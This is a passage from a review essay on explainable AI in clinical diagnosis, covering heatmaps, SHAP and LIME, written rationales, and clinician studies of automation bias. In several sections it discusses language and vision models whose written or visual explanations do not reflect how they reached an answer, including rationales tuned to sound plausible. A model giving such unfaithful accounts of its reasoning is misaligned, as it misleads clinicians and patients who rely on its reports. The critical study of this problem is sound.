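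Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, studied a task closer to reading a medical rationale. Their 208 participants decided whether to rely on an AI's verdict about a factual claim or do more research, and could click to open the documents behind the verdict. They used these documents less often when they also had a written explanation, but turned to them when the explanation seemed insufficient or flawed.

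This suggests that people can rely on a written explanation instead of checking the answer. A convincing explanation of a wrong answer would then do harm because the reader would see no reason to look further. The researchers' pilot sessions are consistent with this. When people had the documents and no time limit, they often concentrated on the evidence and paid little attention to the AI, so the researchers changed the task and limited the time to five minutes per claim.

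Taking more time may not be enough to catch a wrong answer. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), the time people spent was almost unrelated to their accuracy (correlation 0.10). Hard cases take longer and also produce more errors, which could hide a benefit from taking more time. But people can also spend a long time on a persuasive text without checking any of its claims.

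### Mental load

Explanations may also give people too much to take in. A clinician already keeping a history, blood results and a scan in mind may be unable to assess five more reasons, and so fall back on the AI's answer. Unlike a clinician who doesn't check because it takes too much effort, she would fail to check even if she were determined to.

*The Transparency Paradox in Explainable AI* (2026) develops a theory along these lines. It cites a 2021 study by Wanner and colleagues in which physicians reached 55% performance with high-effort explanations of the whole model and 81% to 87% with low-effort explanations of single predictions. The two types of explanation also contain different information, so effort may not have caused the difference. The theory paper also does not describe other people's experiments very reliably. It cites a study by Buçinca and colleagues as evidence that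 too much transparency overwhelms people, but Vasconcelos and colleagues describe that study as a test of ways to make people think harder.

The most relevant evidence from clinicians is mixed. In *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, Wysocki, Davies and colleagues (2023) showed 23 health professionals ten invented patients who had both cancer and COVID-19. A tool called CORONET recommended whether to admit each patient to hospital. For the first five patients, participants saw only its recommendation and a risk score. For the other five, they also saw a chart of past patients and a list of influential measurements.

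Many participants found that the explanations added work, and some relied on the tool more. But Wysocki and colleagues report that explanations reduced automation bias. Each set of five patients included only one whom the tool would wrongly send home, and participants always saw the set with explanations second. The patients may have differed in difficulty, or the participants may have become warier with practice, so we can't tell from this study whether the explanations helped or overloaded them.

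### How could researchers tell these accounts apart?

Most existing results fit more than one account. Longer explanations, for instance, may raise confidence because they look impressive, are tedious to check or overload the reader. But the accounts make different predictions about what would reduce acceptance of wrong advice and how the same change would affect acceptance of right advice.

| Account | Change that should reduce acceptance of wrong advice | Expected effect on right advice |
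|---|---|---|
| Fluency | Put the same reasons in clumsy prose | People accept it less too |
| Anchoring | Show the reasons before naming the AI's answer | People accept it less too |
| Cost of checking | Make the reasons quicker to check, or raise the stakes | People accept it as often or more |
| Mental load | Remove other demands on the reader's attention | People accept it as often or more |

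A useful experiment would give clinicians the same right and wrong diagnoses with the same reasons, and randomly vary how the reasons are worded, how easy they are to check and the reward for a correct answer. It would need a group that saw the diagnoses without reasons, and cases that the clinicians could usually diagnose unaided. Varying the reward would be particularly informative because clinicians who choose not to check, to save effort, should respond to a higher reward much more than clinicians who are overloaded. The results of the maze experiments fit choice better than overload, but the participants had no patients to look after.

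The accounts may also explain different findings. The effort of checking accounts well for explanations that fail to prevent errors, since an explanation that is hard to check gives clinicians little help in spotting a mistake. By itself, it does not account for explanations that cause more errors. The written directions in the mazes did no better or worse than the advice alone, but the explanations in Wuhan made students worse when the AI was wrong. These students had no documents to check, although an explanation may have discouraged them from thinking a question through for themselves. The simpler interpretation is that they took the presence of a plausible reason as a sign that the answer was right.

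## Does an explanation show how the model reached its answer?

Chest X-ray models sometimes learn the quirks of a hospital or a scanner instead of the signs of disease. When a model answers "Pneumonia" because of such a quirk, its explanation may still show a sensible medical reason, such as a red patch over the lower right lung. A physician who sees the patch will assume that the answer came from something in it. This explanation has low faithfulness, because it doesn't match what the model computed, but it may have high plausibility, which is how convincing it looks to a human reader.

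### How Grad-CAM makes a heatmap

Many heatmaps come from Grad-CAM, a method introduced in the paper *Grad-CAM* (2016). It works on networks that turn an image into a coarse grid before giving an answer. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) used a network whose final grid has 10 × 10 squares. Each square holds 1,024 numbers, called activations, which measure how strongly each learned pattern is present there. The network averages each pattern's activations over the grid and combines the averages into a score for each finding.

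To explain a pneumonia score *z*, Grad-CAM first works out how much *z* would rise if a pattern's activation rose slightly. This rate of change is the gradient. Averaging it over all *N* squares gives pattern *k* a weight:

weight*ₖ* = (1/*N*) × sum over squares *s* of ∂*z*/∂*Aₖ*(*s*),

where *Aₖ*(*s*) is the activation of pattern *k* in square *s*. The heat in each square is then

heat(*s*) = max(0, sum over patterns *k* of weight*ₖ* × *Aₖ*(*s*)).

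The software stretches the grid to the size of the X-ray and colours it in. In an invented example, two patterns have weights 2 and −1. A square with activations 3 and 1 gets a heat of 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5. A square with activations 1 and 4 gets 2 × 1 − 1 × 4 = −2, which the software changes to zero, leaving the square blank. That square held evidence against pneumonia, but it looks irrelevant on the screen.

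The sum also doesn't show which patterns were present, so a hot square could mean fluid, infected tissue or the edge of a rib. For the man with heart failure, maps for "pneumonia" and "heart failure" could colour the same shadow. The physician has to guess which patterns the model detected there, and she will probably guess something medically reasonable.

For networks of this kind, the map is exact in the sense that its values, before the negative ones are set to zero, add up to a total proportional to the score, apart from a constant. But Chapagai and colleagues point out that this makes the map a rearrangement of the score, not an independent check on it. When the model raises a false alarm, the misleading evidence usually lies inside the chest, just as real evidence does.

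### How SHAP and LIME rank measurements

SHAP starts from the model's average prediction and adds the patient's measurements one at a time. Suppose a model's average estimate of the chance of pneumonia is 20%, and its estimate for this patient is 84%. Given only his temperature, it would estimate 40%, and given only his white cell count, 60%. Adding temperature first gives it 20 points and the white cell count the remaining 44. The reverse order gives the white cell count 40 points and temperature 24. SHAP averages each measurement's points across the two orders, so temperature gets 22 and the white cell count 42, which add up to the 64-point rise.

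LIME creates many altered copies of the patient's data, runs the model on each, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. The weights depend on how much the copies differ from the original. SHAP replaces the measurements it leaves out with values from other patients, so its numbers depend on which patients it uses. Neither method shows whether the model's use of a measurement was sensible. The list would look the same even if the man's white cell count were high because he takes steroids.

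The methods can also disagree about a single prediction. Chapagai and colleagues applied all three to chest X-rays and measured how much each explanation concentrated on the chest. For the network described above, the results from Grad-CAM and SHAP correlated fairly well (0.66 to 0.79), but LIME's correlated much less with either (0.06 to 0.45). The methods calculate different things, so this doesn't necessarily mean that any of them is broken. But a clinician who sees only one explanation can't tell whether another method would have given a different one.

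### Scrambling the model

If an explanation describes what a model has learned, it should change when that learning is destroyed. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested this in two ways. They first replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output end, and compared the heatmaps before and after. They then trained a new network on data with shuffled labels. This network could memorise the wrong labels, but it did no better than guessing on new images.

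Grad-CAM and the plain gradient passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation failed, as did Guided Grad-CAM, which combines it with Grad-CAM. Their maps hardly changed even when every weight in the network was random, and they closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without using the model.

Two other methods had mixed results. Their numerical output changed when the network was scrambled, but the outline of a bird remained visible in the map, so a person could easily have thought the explanation was sound. The test images were everyday photographs, handwritten digits and clothing, but the lesson also applies to medicine, because X-rays are full of edges that look anatomically meaningful.

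Passing this test shows only that a map depends on the model somehow, not that it marks the evidence behind a particular answer. The Grad-CAM maps that Chapagai and colleagues made easily passed a similar test but were poor at revealing the model's errors.

### Comparing heatmaps with radiologists' outlines

A more common test is whether the heatmap falls where a radiologist would look. In 2022, Saporta and colleagues published a set of chest X-rays on which radiologists had outlined the findings. Other radiologists marked the same findings separately, so heatmaps can be compared with human performance. *XBench* (2025) describes the gap between heatmaps and experts on this benchmark as large.

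Chapagai and colleagues used 520 of its findings to test two newer models. The hottest point fell inside the outline for 57.5% of findings with the first model and 38.1% with the second. Radiologists' marks fell inside it 88.8% of the time. The results varied widely by disease. The first model's maps located an enlarged heart 96% of the time on X-rays from the hospital that supplied the training data, but located thickening of the lung's lining only 5% of the time on X-rays from Hanoi.

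These figures measure plausibility, although developers sometimes present them as measures of faithfulness. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model that drafts radiology reports, calls this kind of hit rate a "fidelity score". Suppose a model detects a collapsed lung by spotting the drain that doctors insert to treat it. A faithful heatmap would mark the drain and score badly. A program that always coloured the usual site of a disease could score well without using the model at all.

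Something close to the second case may already happen. Researchers at the International Institute of Information Technology in Hyderabad compared radiologists' outlines with heatmaps from four models that accept both images and text. According to a Russian news report, *Медицинский ИИ научился рисовать красивые тепловые карты* (2026), the heatmaps for typical cases were no more accurate than simple templates built from average positions. Two of the models, MAIRA-2 and MedGemma, clearly followed the individual image, but only in unusual cases. *Beyond Diagnosis* (Gosai, Kavishwar and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in GPT-4, which located findings well when their position in the body was fixed but poorly when it varied.

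In The New Indian Express' *What AI sees in an X-ray may not be what doctors see*, Syed Faizan, the Hyderabad study's principal investigator, offers a possible reason: the models may produce a diagnosis first and then use it to place the heatmap, since their maps became less accurate when the researchers removed the diagnostic information. Two measures of plausibility can also rank the same models differently. In a part of the study that covered 124 cases, two radiologists rated the heatmaps and preferred MedGemma's, although MAIRA-2's overlapped better with the outlines.

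Experts' grades of a heatmap don't show whether it reflects how the model reached its answer. In *Cross-modal triage network* (2026), experts graded 116 heatmaps from a chest X-ray model and judged 54.3% acceptable. They gave 31 maps the lowest grade, mostly because the colour fell on pacemaker leads and other devices instead of the disease. These maps were wrong if the model didn't base its answers on the devices, but if it did, they were the most valuable in the set because they exposed this flaw.

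### Hiding parts of the image

To find out what a model used, researchers have to change the image and see whether the answer changes. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, divided each chest X-ray into 256 squares, hid one square at a time, and measured how much this weakened the model's preference for its answer. They then compared these measurements with the model's attention, the internal weights that developers of image-and-text models often display as a heatmap.

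The correlation was −0.10 for MedGemma and −0.12 for Qwen3-VL, a general-purpose model. These values are so close to zero that the heatmaps were essentially unrelated to what mattered to the models' answers, although Sadanandan and Behzadan stress that the values are negative. On a second set of X-rays, MedGemma's correlation was slightly positive, at 0.06.

The heatmaps understated how much MedGemma relied on the diseased area and greatly overstated how much Qwen3-VL did. For MedGemma, the area that radiologists had boxed as diseased held 8.7% of the heatmap but 14.8% of the measured influence on the answer. For Qwen3-VL, it held 19.8% of the heatmap but only 3.1% of the influence.

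This test has weaknesses too. Hiding one square leaves most of a large abnormality visible, so the model may not need the missing piece, and a grey square is itself unusual on an X-ray. The researchers also tested two conventional X-ray classifiers to show that heatmaps can succeed. The classifiers' Grad-CAM maps matched radiologists' outlines better than chance, but this again shows plausibility rather than faithfulness. In a test closer to faithfulness, the researchers uncovered an image bit by bit, starting with the parts one classifier's map rated highest. This scored 0.690 on a scale from 0 to 1, a small but real advantage over the 0.666 scored when they uncovered the parts in random order.

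*Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* describes a stricter test. The researchers edited X-rays to confirm that a particular region had caused the model's answer, then checked whether explanation methods could find it. The 11 methods they tried on six models often missed the region, whether the model answered directly or reasoned step by step first.

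### Written rationales

A language model produces text one piece at a time, calculating each piece from everything that came before. The reasons it writes can therefore influence its diagnosis only if they come before it. In Spitzer and colleagues' experiment with radiologists, asking GPT-4 for step-by-step reasoning did change some of its diagnoses. But a diagnosis may also depend on something the text never mentions, because the calculation involves billions of numbers and a model can learn to write convincing medical prose without learning to describe that calculation.

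GPT-4 also reached some correct diagnoses in that experiment through faulty reasoning, which suggests that its answers did not always depend on the steps it wrote down. In the dermatology experiments by Xu and colleagues, GPT-4V justified another model's diagnosis without access to that model's calculation, so its written reasons could hardly have shown how that model reached the diagnosis.

Developers may also train a model to give reasons that sound like an expert's. The chip maker NVIDIA built a chest X-ray model from recordings of radiologists thinking aloud, and says the model's step-by-step output mirrors their thinking. This could well make the output more useful and easier to check. But the model's explanations sound plausible because it was trained to imitate radiologists, so the resemblance is not evidence that it reached its answer the way they would.

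The best medical evidence that a model's explanation may not match how it reached its answer comes from tests that remove the image. Sadanandan and Behzadan report that LLaVA-RAD, a radiology model, gave the same answer to yes-or-no questions 99.1% of the time when it received only the text. If such a model wrote that the heart's outline looked wide, it is very unlikely to have reached its answer that way, even if the heart was enlarged.

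According to *AI system curbs hallucinations in automated chest X-ray reports* (Page, 2026), a model relies more on its own words and less on the image as its report grows. Once it has mentioned an enlarged heart, it may also report fluid in the lungs because the two often occur together. To detect this, researchers at the University at Buffalo hide the relevant part of the X-ray and check whether the model still reports the finding.

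These results show that a medical model's text can be independent of the image it describes, but they don't measure how often the model's stated reasons differ from how it reached its answer. Researchers could test this more directly by planting a misleading cue, such as a note that a colleague suspects pneumonia, and counting how often the cue changes the diagnosis without appearing in the explanation.

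### Should validation replace explanations?

In *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2021, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued that current explanation methods cannot justify a model's decision about a single patient, and that clinicians should rely on validation instead. Validation means comparing the model's answers with confirmed diagnoses for many patients, preferably including some from hospitals that supplied no training data. The argument is strong because an explanation can justify a decision only if it accurately reports the model's reason and shows that the reason was good. A heatmap reports the reason imperfectly and provides almost no evidence that it was good.

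The study by Chapagai and colleagues supports this view. They trained two models on X-rays from one American hospital and tested them there, at Stanford, and at two hospitals in Hanoi. One model detected 42% of cases of fluid in the lungs at the first hospital, but fewer than 1% at Stanford with the same settings. Validation on local patients would expose this failure, but a heatmap beside each positive finding would not, because the model reported almost no positive findings.

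They also tested whether explanations could identify the model's false alarms. In Hanoi, 56.6% of this model's positive findings were wrong. Keeping only the half the model was most confident about lowered the figure to 42.1%, while keeping the half whose heatmaps were most concentrated on the chest lowered it to 50.3%. At the original hospital, selecting by heatmap raised the figure slightly. Combining heatmaps with confidence improved almost nothing over using confidence alone.

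This test of heatmaps was crude because it measured only whether the colour fell on the chest or elsewhere. Radiologists would notice whether it fell on the right part of the lung, but none took part. Validation is also limited, because it can show a hospital that a model is wrong for one patient in ten but not which patient. Even with the model's confidence as a guide, about four in every ten findings in Hanoi were false alarms.

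Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, including Marzyeh Ghassemi, go further in their position paper *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026). They argue that if a separate explanation matched a model completely, the model would no longer be a mystery and would need no explanation. They conclude that any explanation a model does need is either unfaithful or impossible to verify as faithful. This seems too strong, because an explanation can be accurate about one aspect of a model without reproducing all of it. For example, hiding part of an image shows whether the model's answer depends on that part.

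Afroogh and colleagues accept that explanations can help developers find faults. A developer can look at thousands of heatmaps, notice that many mark pacemakers, and then hide the pacemakers to see whether the model's answers change. One misleading heatmap matters little here, because the heatmaps only suggest what to test. *Grad-CAM* also reports that its heatmaps helped untrained people tell a stronger network from a weaker one. People can make that judgement about a whole model even if some heatmaps are wrong. A clinician, however, has a single heatmap for the patient and usually can't test whether the marked area affected the answer.

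Another reply is to use models that need no separate explanation. CURB-65, a score for the severity of pneumonia, gives one point each for confusion, high blood urea, rapid breathing, low blood pressure and an age of 65 or more. Adding the points is the entire calculation, so the explanation can't differ from the model. This works well for a handful of measurements but is difficult for images. A model could first detect signs such as fluid or an enlarged heart and then combine them by a simple rule, but the step from the image to the signs would usually be opaque. A fully transparent model can also be wrong, and its explanation may then be as persuasive as any other explanation.

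### Faithfulness and plausibility when the advice is wrong

Suppose the man with heart failure also has a pacemaker. The table shows what the physician might see if the model wrongly diagnosed him with pneumonia.

| | Plausible explanation | Implausible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful** | The model mistook fluid for infection, and the heatmap marks the fluid. | The model relied on the pacemaker, and the heatmap marks the pacemaker. |
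| **Unfaithful** | The model relied on the pacemaker, but the heatmap marks the shadow in the lung. | The model mistook fluid for infection, but the heatmap marks the pacemaker. |

Both explanations in the left-hand column put her at risk, because each gives her a medically sensible reason to accept the wrong diagnosis. The unfaithful one is worse because it hides a fault she might otherwise have recognised. The faithful one at least lets her examine the evidence that led to the model's error, and she may realise that it is fluid. But she would see the same red patch in both cases, so she couldn't tell which explanation was faithful.

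The explanations in the right-hand column give her a reason to doubt the advice. Designers who add a heatmap as a safeguard hope for the faithful one, though it may not be enough. In the trial by Jabbour and colleagues, the biased model's heatmaps highlighted irrelevant regions, but this did not alert clinicians. The unfaithful one might help her avoid this error by luck, but if the advice had been right, the same heatmap could have led her to reject it, much as the overlay did for the optometrists at Moorfields.

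## What have developers optimised and tested explanations for?

Ud Din and colleagues found 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. Only six directly measured whether the explanations kept clinicians from accepting wrong advice. Researchers were far more likely to ask whether clinicians understood the explanations, trusted the system or found it useful. These are reasonable goals for developers, but an explanation can meet them all without helping a physician see that a man with heart failure doesn't have pneumonia.

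### Finding faults in the model

*Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, by Liao, Zhang and colleagues, treats debugging a model and supporting a decision as separate uses of explanations. A developer debugging a model wants to know whether it has learned a misleading association, such as treating a pacemaker as a sign of disease. If heatmaps reveal one, she can retrain the model, and patients benefit even if no clinician sees a heatmap. The heatmaps' usefulness for debugging is therefore little reason for a hospital to display them beside the model's advice.

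Debugging may also change which mistakes reach hospitals. Developers notice odd-looking heatmaps and fix the faults behind them, so mistakes with sensible-looking heatmaps are more likely to go unfixed. This is an inference from how debugging works, and none of the experiments described so far tested it.

Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017), in *Explainable AI*, argued that most AI researchers were building explanations for themselves instead of for the intended users. Of the 17 papers about explainable AI on the reading list of a 2017 workshop on the subject, 14 presented something that could be evaluated, and only four of those had tested it on people. Miller and colleagues call their survey light and only illustrative, but the complaint still partly applies in medicine. Ud Din and colleagues rejected 90 articles after reading them in full because no health professional had evaluated the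 explanations, and only 12 of the 51 studies they kept had appeared in journals mainly for practising clinicians.

Miller and colleagues' remedy is to learn from research on how people explain things to each other. According to that research, people like explanations that are simple, cover many events and fit what they already know, and they don't judge an explanation mainly by how likely its stated cause is to be true. Miller and colleagues suggest adding such preferences to the criteria for AI explanations. A physician would probably find the resulting explanations easier to use, but also more convincing when the advice was wrong. Testing explanations on people is an improvement only if the tests cover the decisions those people make.

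### Looking right to experts

Plausibility remains a standard criterion for evaluating explanations. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, lists it with faithfulness as one of the two usual perspectives. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, finds that most authors list it among the things that make a model interpretable, partly because it improves acceptance. Researchers usually score plausibility by comparing an explanation with what a person would have marked or written, as in the tests against radiologists' outlines. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) argues that such scores provide no useful information about how the model works.

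Developers can also train an explanation method to be plausible. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) gives the example of a separate text generator trained on explanations written by people. Suppose developers train one to take a chest X-ray model's diagnosis and write what a radiologist would write in support of it. For pneumonia, it learns to mention a shadow at the base of a lung and a raised temperature. The man with heart failure has both. If the model wrongly outputs "Pneumonia" because of his pacemaker, the generator will write its usual paragraph about pneumonia, and every observation in it will be true. Its training never rewarded it for writing a weaker explanation when the diagnosis was wrong.

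The table uses invented figures to show how this can affect decisions. The model is right for 800 of 1,000 patients, and radiologists judge whether each explanation is convincing.

| | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice with a convincing explanation | 680 of 800 | 760 of 800 |
| Wrong advice with a convincing explanation | 70 of 200 | 170 of 200 |
| All convincing explanations (the plausibility score) | 75% | 93% |

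The tuned method scores much better on plausibility. If clinicians accept advice when its explanation convinces them and reject it otherwise, tuning reduces the number of times they reject correct advice from 120 to 40, but raises the number of times they accept wrong advice from 70 to 170. In total, they misjudge 210 pieces of advice instead of 190.

Before tuning, an unconvincing explanation was a useful warning, because the advice was wrong for 130 of the 250 patients given one. After tuning, only 30 of the 200 mistakes come with an unconvincing explanation. A better score would be the percentage of right advice that has a convincing explanation minus the percentage of wrong advice that has one. Tuning would lower this score from 50 points to 10.

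*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) raises the related objection that pursuing plausibility is an ethical issue, because the developer's interest is in persuading users of a decision, whereas users want to understand it. There is also reason to expect harm, because according to *Sensible AI* (2022), people who have a plausible account tend not to look for an accurate one. Its example is a radiologist who sees a heatmap from a model that relies on a spurious pattern and doesn't try to interpret the heatmap accurately.

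Jin and colleagues go further in *Rethinking AI Explainability and Plausibility* (2023), calling the optimisation and evaluation of explanations for plausibility "sometimes harmful, and always ineffective" for its purposes. They later revised the paper as *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023). The group's earlier paper, *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task* (2022), seems to take the opposite view, arguing that clinicians can verify an AI's decisions and find errors by judging how plausible its explanations are.

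The two positions are compatible if clinicians judge the plausibility of explanations and developers do not try to maximise it. Clinicians can treat an odd explanation as a warning only if developers have not trained the system to avoid them. The explanation also has to be faithful, or its oddness is weak evidence about the quality of the advice.

Other writers defend plausibility as a criterion. *Understanding User Preferences in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) says an explanation must be plausible to serve any purpose, because people would hardly trust a system whose recommendations made no sense to them. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) more cautiously treats plausibility as one of five criteria, and one of the experts it quotes warns that a false explanation could be more dangerous in medicine than elsewhere. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models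 Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) says explanations should be both plausible and faithful. Clinicians need explanations they can make sense of, which justifies requiring a minimum of clarity and medical relevance but not preferring whichever method convinces the most people.

### Satisfaction and ease of use

An explanation can improve people's opinion of a system without changing its diagnoses. In *Examining the effect of explanation on satisfaction and trust* (Alam and Mueller, 2021), 80 American students played patients with stomach complaints who consulted a simulated AI over six imaginary weeks. The AI first diagnosed irritable bowel syndrome, then changed its diagnosis to coeliac disease when the symptoms worsened. One group saw a chart of likely diseases each week and a short text about the AI's reasons. Another saw a general introduction to the AI's method, and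 a third saw no explanation.

All the students received the same diagnoses, but those given weekly explanations were more satisfied around the time the diagnosis changed and rated the AI as more accurate. This may benefit a worried patient deciding whether to continue a treatment. However, a developer who used the ratings to measure accuracy would wrongly conclude that adding a chart had improved it.

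Clinicians' ratings of explanations can be equally uninformative about their decisions. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025) asked ten clinicians at a hospital in Pavia, Italy, about predictions of whether COVID-19 patients needed admission. Each clinician saw ten real cases, with three explanations per case: a SHAP ranking of the measurements, a small decision tree, and a diagram from a second model designed to be readable. They rated how understandable each explanation was and how much it helped them make a proper decision, which the researchers call actionability. They also said whether they agreed with the prediction.

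SHAP received the highest ratings on both questions, so a hospital that chose by ratings would choose it. But the clinicians agreed with an average of 86% of the predictions, although the researchers had picked cases so that half of the predictions were wrong. Even if the clinicians agreed with all 50 correct predictions in every 100, they must also have accepted 36 of the 50 wrong ones, or 72%. Ud Din and colleagues mistakenly report the 86% as the rate for misclassified cases alone.

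The experiment shows that clinicians can rate explanations as helpful to their decisions while accepting most of the wrong advice that comes with them, but it doesn't show that the explanations caused this agreement. Every clinician saw all three explanations at once, so we can't compare their decisions with ones based on the predictions alone, or tell whether SHAP misled people more than the tree did. The right predictions always came first, which may have built trust. A prediction counted as wrong if it differed from what the hospital had done during the pandemic. Interviews with two of the clinicians suggested that many of these cases were borderline, so some of the agreement may have been reasonable.

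### Studies that show only correct advice

In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, Gomez, Smith and colleagues (2024) recruited 121 American physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners who treat patients remotely. Participants used a short description and a photograph to judge whether each patient had strep throat, a bacterial infection. For the first four patients, they also saw the Centor score, a standard estimate of the chance of infection based on signs such as fever and swollen glands. For the next four, they saw a mock AI's diagnosis with either the AI's error rates, a chart of the features that had influenced the diagnosis, or similar photographs.

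The researchers showed participants only correct AI advice, because they had only a few cases and wanted to keep the study short. Participants agreed with the Centor score 42% of the time and with the AI 63% to 76% of the time, depending on the addition, and these were therefore also their rates of correct diagnosis. An explanation that made participants accept any advice would have scored 100%. The researchers acknowledge that agreeing with wrong advice has different consequences.

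Participants recognised just 10% of strep throat infections with the Centor score and about 61% with the AI, but much of that gap probably arose because the AI gave a definite answer. The score put the likelihood of infection at only 11% to 17% for patients who had strep throat, so a participant who read it correctly would usually have answered "negative". No group saw the AI's diagnosis alone, so the study can't show how much the explanations contributed.

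Gaube and colleagues also used only correct advice in an earlier X-ray experiment, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (2023), but they did isolate the effect of the explanation. Radiologists and other physicians read eight chest X-rays, each with written advice, and some of the images also had marks showing where the finding was. The marks raised non-radiologists' accuracy by 5.7 percentage points. Radiologists gained 3.4 points, which was not statistically significant. Non-radiologists also rated the same advice slightly better when it came with marks, by 0.24 points on a seven-point scale.

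This is good evidence that marks help non-specialists to use correct advice, and the paper's title is limited to that finding. To decide whether to show the marks, a hospital would also need to know how much they worsen performance when the advice is wrong. If its AI were right 80% of the time, the marks would do net harm only if these physicians lost more than about 23 points on wrong advice because of them (0.8 × 5.7 / 0.2). Lay people and medical students lost 5 to 7 points with written explanations in the experiments by Xu and by Khanna, so a net benefit seems likely, but the experiment on marks could not have detected a loss of any size.

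### Opinions and decisions

Of the 51 studies reviewed by Ud Din and colleagues, 33 measured trust or confidence directly and 34 measured clinicians' decisions or accuracy. But the review also places 21 studies in categories that involve no diagnostic task, which would leave at most 30 that measured decisions. At least four studies must therefore be counted both as measuring decisions and as having no diagnostic task. Roughly three fifths of the studies measured what clinicians did, and the rest recorded only what they thought of the explanations.

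The search terms included "surveys" and "questionnaires", which may have inflated the share of opinion studies. The reviewers also excluded experiments with handmade explanations. Researchers often use these to control exactly when the advice is wrong, so the review missed some of the most relevant experiments. In one of them, Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues (2023) collected 2,760 decisions from 92 radiologists and found that neither heatmaps nor heatmaps with numerical details reduced the radiologists' reliance on wrong suggestions.

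The results look much better for opinions than for safety.

| What researchers measured directly | Studies | Studies with a positive result |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness to clinicians | 22 | 20 (91%) |
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 (73%) |
| Decisions or accuracy | 34 | 23 (68%) |
| Protection from wrong advice | 6 | 2 (33%) |

Six studies are too few for a reliable percentage, and the figure for decisions is probably too high. One of the reviewers' examples of a positive result is a study by Jin, Fatehi and colleagues, in which neurosurgeons improved almost entirely because of the AI's prediction, not the heatmap. The reviewers also report, elsewhere in the review, that the heatmaps brought no significant improvement and that 31% of the changes surgeons made after seeing them were wrong.

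Ud Din and colleagues rated only eight studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. Even these did not all test clinical decisions. One surveyed 97 clinicians about heatmaps without measuring the effect on their diagnoses, and another had 118 participants who were not medical experts.

The reviewers' lists include 24 studies that measured both trust and decisions directly. The review gives the results for each outcome separately, so it doesn't report how often the two diverged within a study. Individual studies show that they can diverge in either direction.

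| Study | Comparison | Stated trust | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carmichael and colleagues | AI diagnosis with overlay, against diagnosis alone | Higher | Lower |
| Rezaeian and colleagues (2025) | More detailed explanations of breast cancer advice, against the simplest display | No significant change | Lower |
| Gomez and colleagues | AI with an addition, against the Centor score | Lower in two of three groups | Higher |
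| Hamm and colleagues (2023) | Interactive explanations of prostate scans | Higher | Higher |

The details for Rezaeian and Hamm come from the review. These four studies are not a representative sample, so the table does not show how common a split between trust and accuracy is. Their results do mean that a rise in trust is no substitute for measuring accuracy.

### The case for trust and usability

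The developers' goals are easier to defend when clinicians reject too much good advice. In the strep throat study, participants rejected 24% to 37% of the advice, all of which was correct. Gaube and colleagues (2024) and Chanda and colleagues found that under-reliance caused more errors than over-reliance. Alam and Mueller argue that patients and clinicians may ignore an accurate diagnosis if it comes without a justification, and suggest that a mediocre system with good explanations might lead to better health than a perfect one without any. In Copenhagen, dispatchers gained little from a model that recognised more cardiac arrests than they did, which shows that an accurate system can have little effect if people don't act on it.

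By the earlier break-even reasoning, this defence is strong where the AI is clearly more accurate than the people it advises, but weaker for specialists who are as accurate as the AI and for groups of patients on whom the AI does badly. A developer can therefore justify aiming for adoption only after measuring how accurate the AI and its users are on the same patients, which a trust questionnaire does not measure.

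Stated trust may not even be a good guide to adoption. Participants in the strep throat study trusted the AI less than the Centor score in two of the three groups, yet followed it much more often. Gomez and colleagues suggest that the score seemed more trustworthy because clinicians know it and professional bodies endorse it. Participants' distrust of the AI seems to have affected whether they wanted a laboratory test more than which diagnosis they chose. In those two groups, they wanted a test for 45% and 51% of the patients without strep throat, compared with 30% when they had the score.

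### Is the choice of goals to blame?

It is well established that researchers often evaluate explanations by people's opinions of them or by their resemblance to expert judgement, and that explanations that score well on these measures can accompany poor decisions. The claim that optimising for these measures causes the poor decisions is mostly an inference.

The dermatology experiment by Xu and colleagues comes closest to directly testing the effect of aiming for plausibility. The researchers told GPT-4V to justify whatever diagnosis it received, so its explanations were written almost purely to be plausible, and they made wrong advice more harmful to lay people. But the researchers did not compare these explanations with text written for another purpose, such as listing the evidence for and against the diagnosis, so any fluent text might have caused the extra harm.

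An explanation can also fail even if nobody tuned it to look plausible. The overlay at Moorfields was more faithful than most explanations, because the AI based its diagnoses on the same coloured map, but the overlay still led optometrists to reject correct advice. Making faithfulness the main goal instead of plausibility would not have prevented that.

A direct test would compare two methods of explaining the same diagnostic model's answers. Developers would select the first method because experts found its explanations convincing, and the second because its explanations were convincing much more often for right answers than for wrong ones. Researchers would randomly assign clinicians to see the model's advice alone or with explanations from one of the methods. They would include enough wrong advice to measure how often clinicians reject it, as well as how often they follow the model. If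 the choice of goal matters, clinicians should reject wrong advice more often with the second method than with the first.

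## What do clinicians and regulators require of an explanation?

Much of what clinicians say they want from an explanation is information about the system's limits. For *What Clinicians Want* (2019), Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues interviewed ten clinicians from the intensive care and emergency departments of a children's hospital in Toronto. They asked the intensive care clinicians to imagine a warning that a patient who had caused no concern was about to have a cardiac arrest, and the emergency clinicians to imagine a warning that a patient who looked well belonged in a high-risk group.

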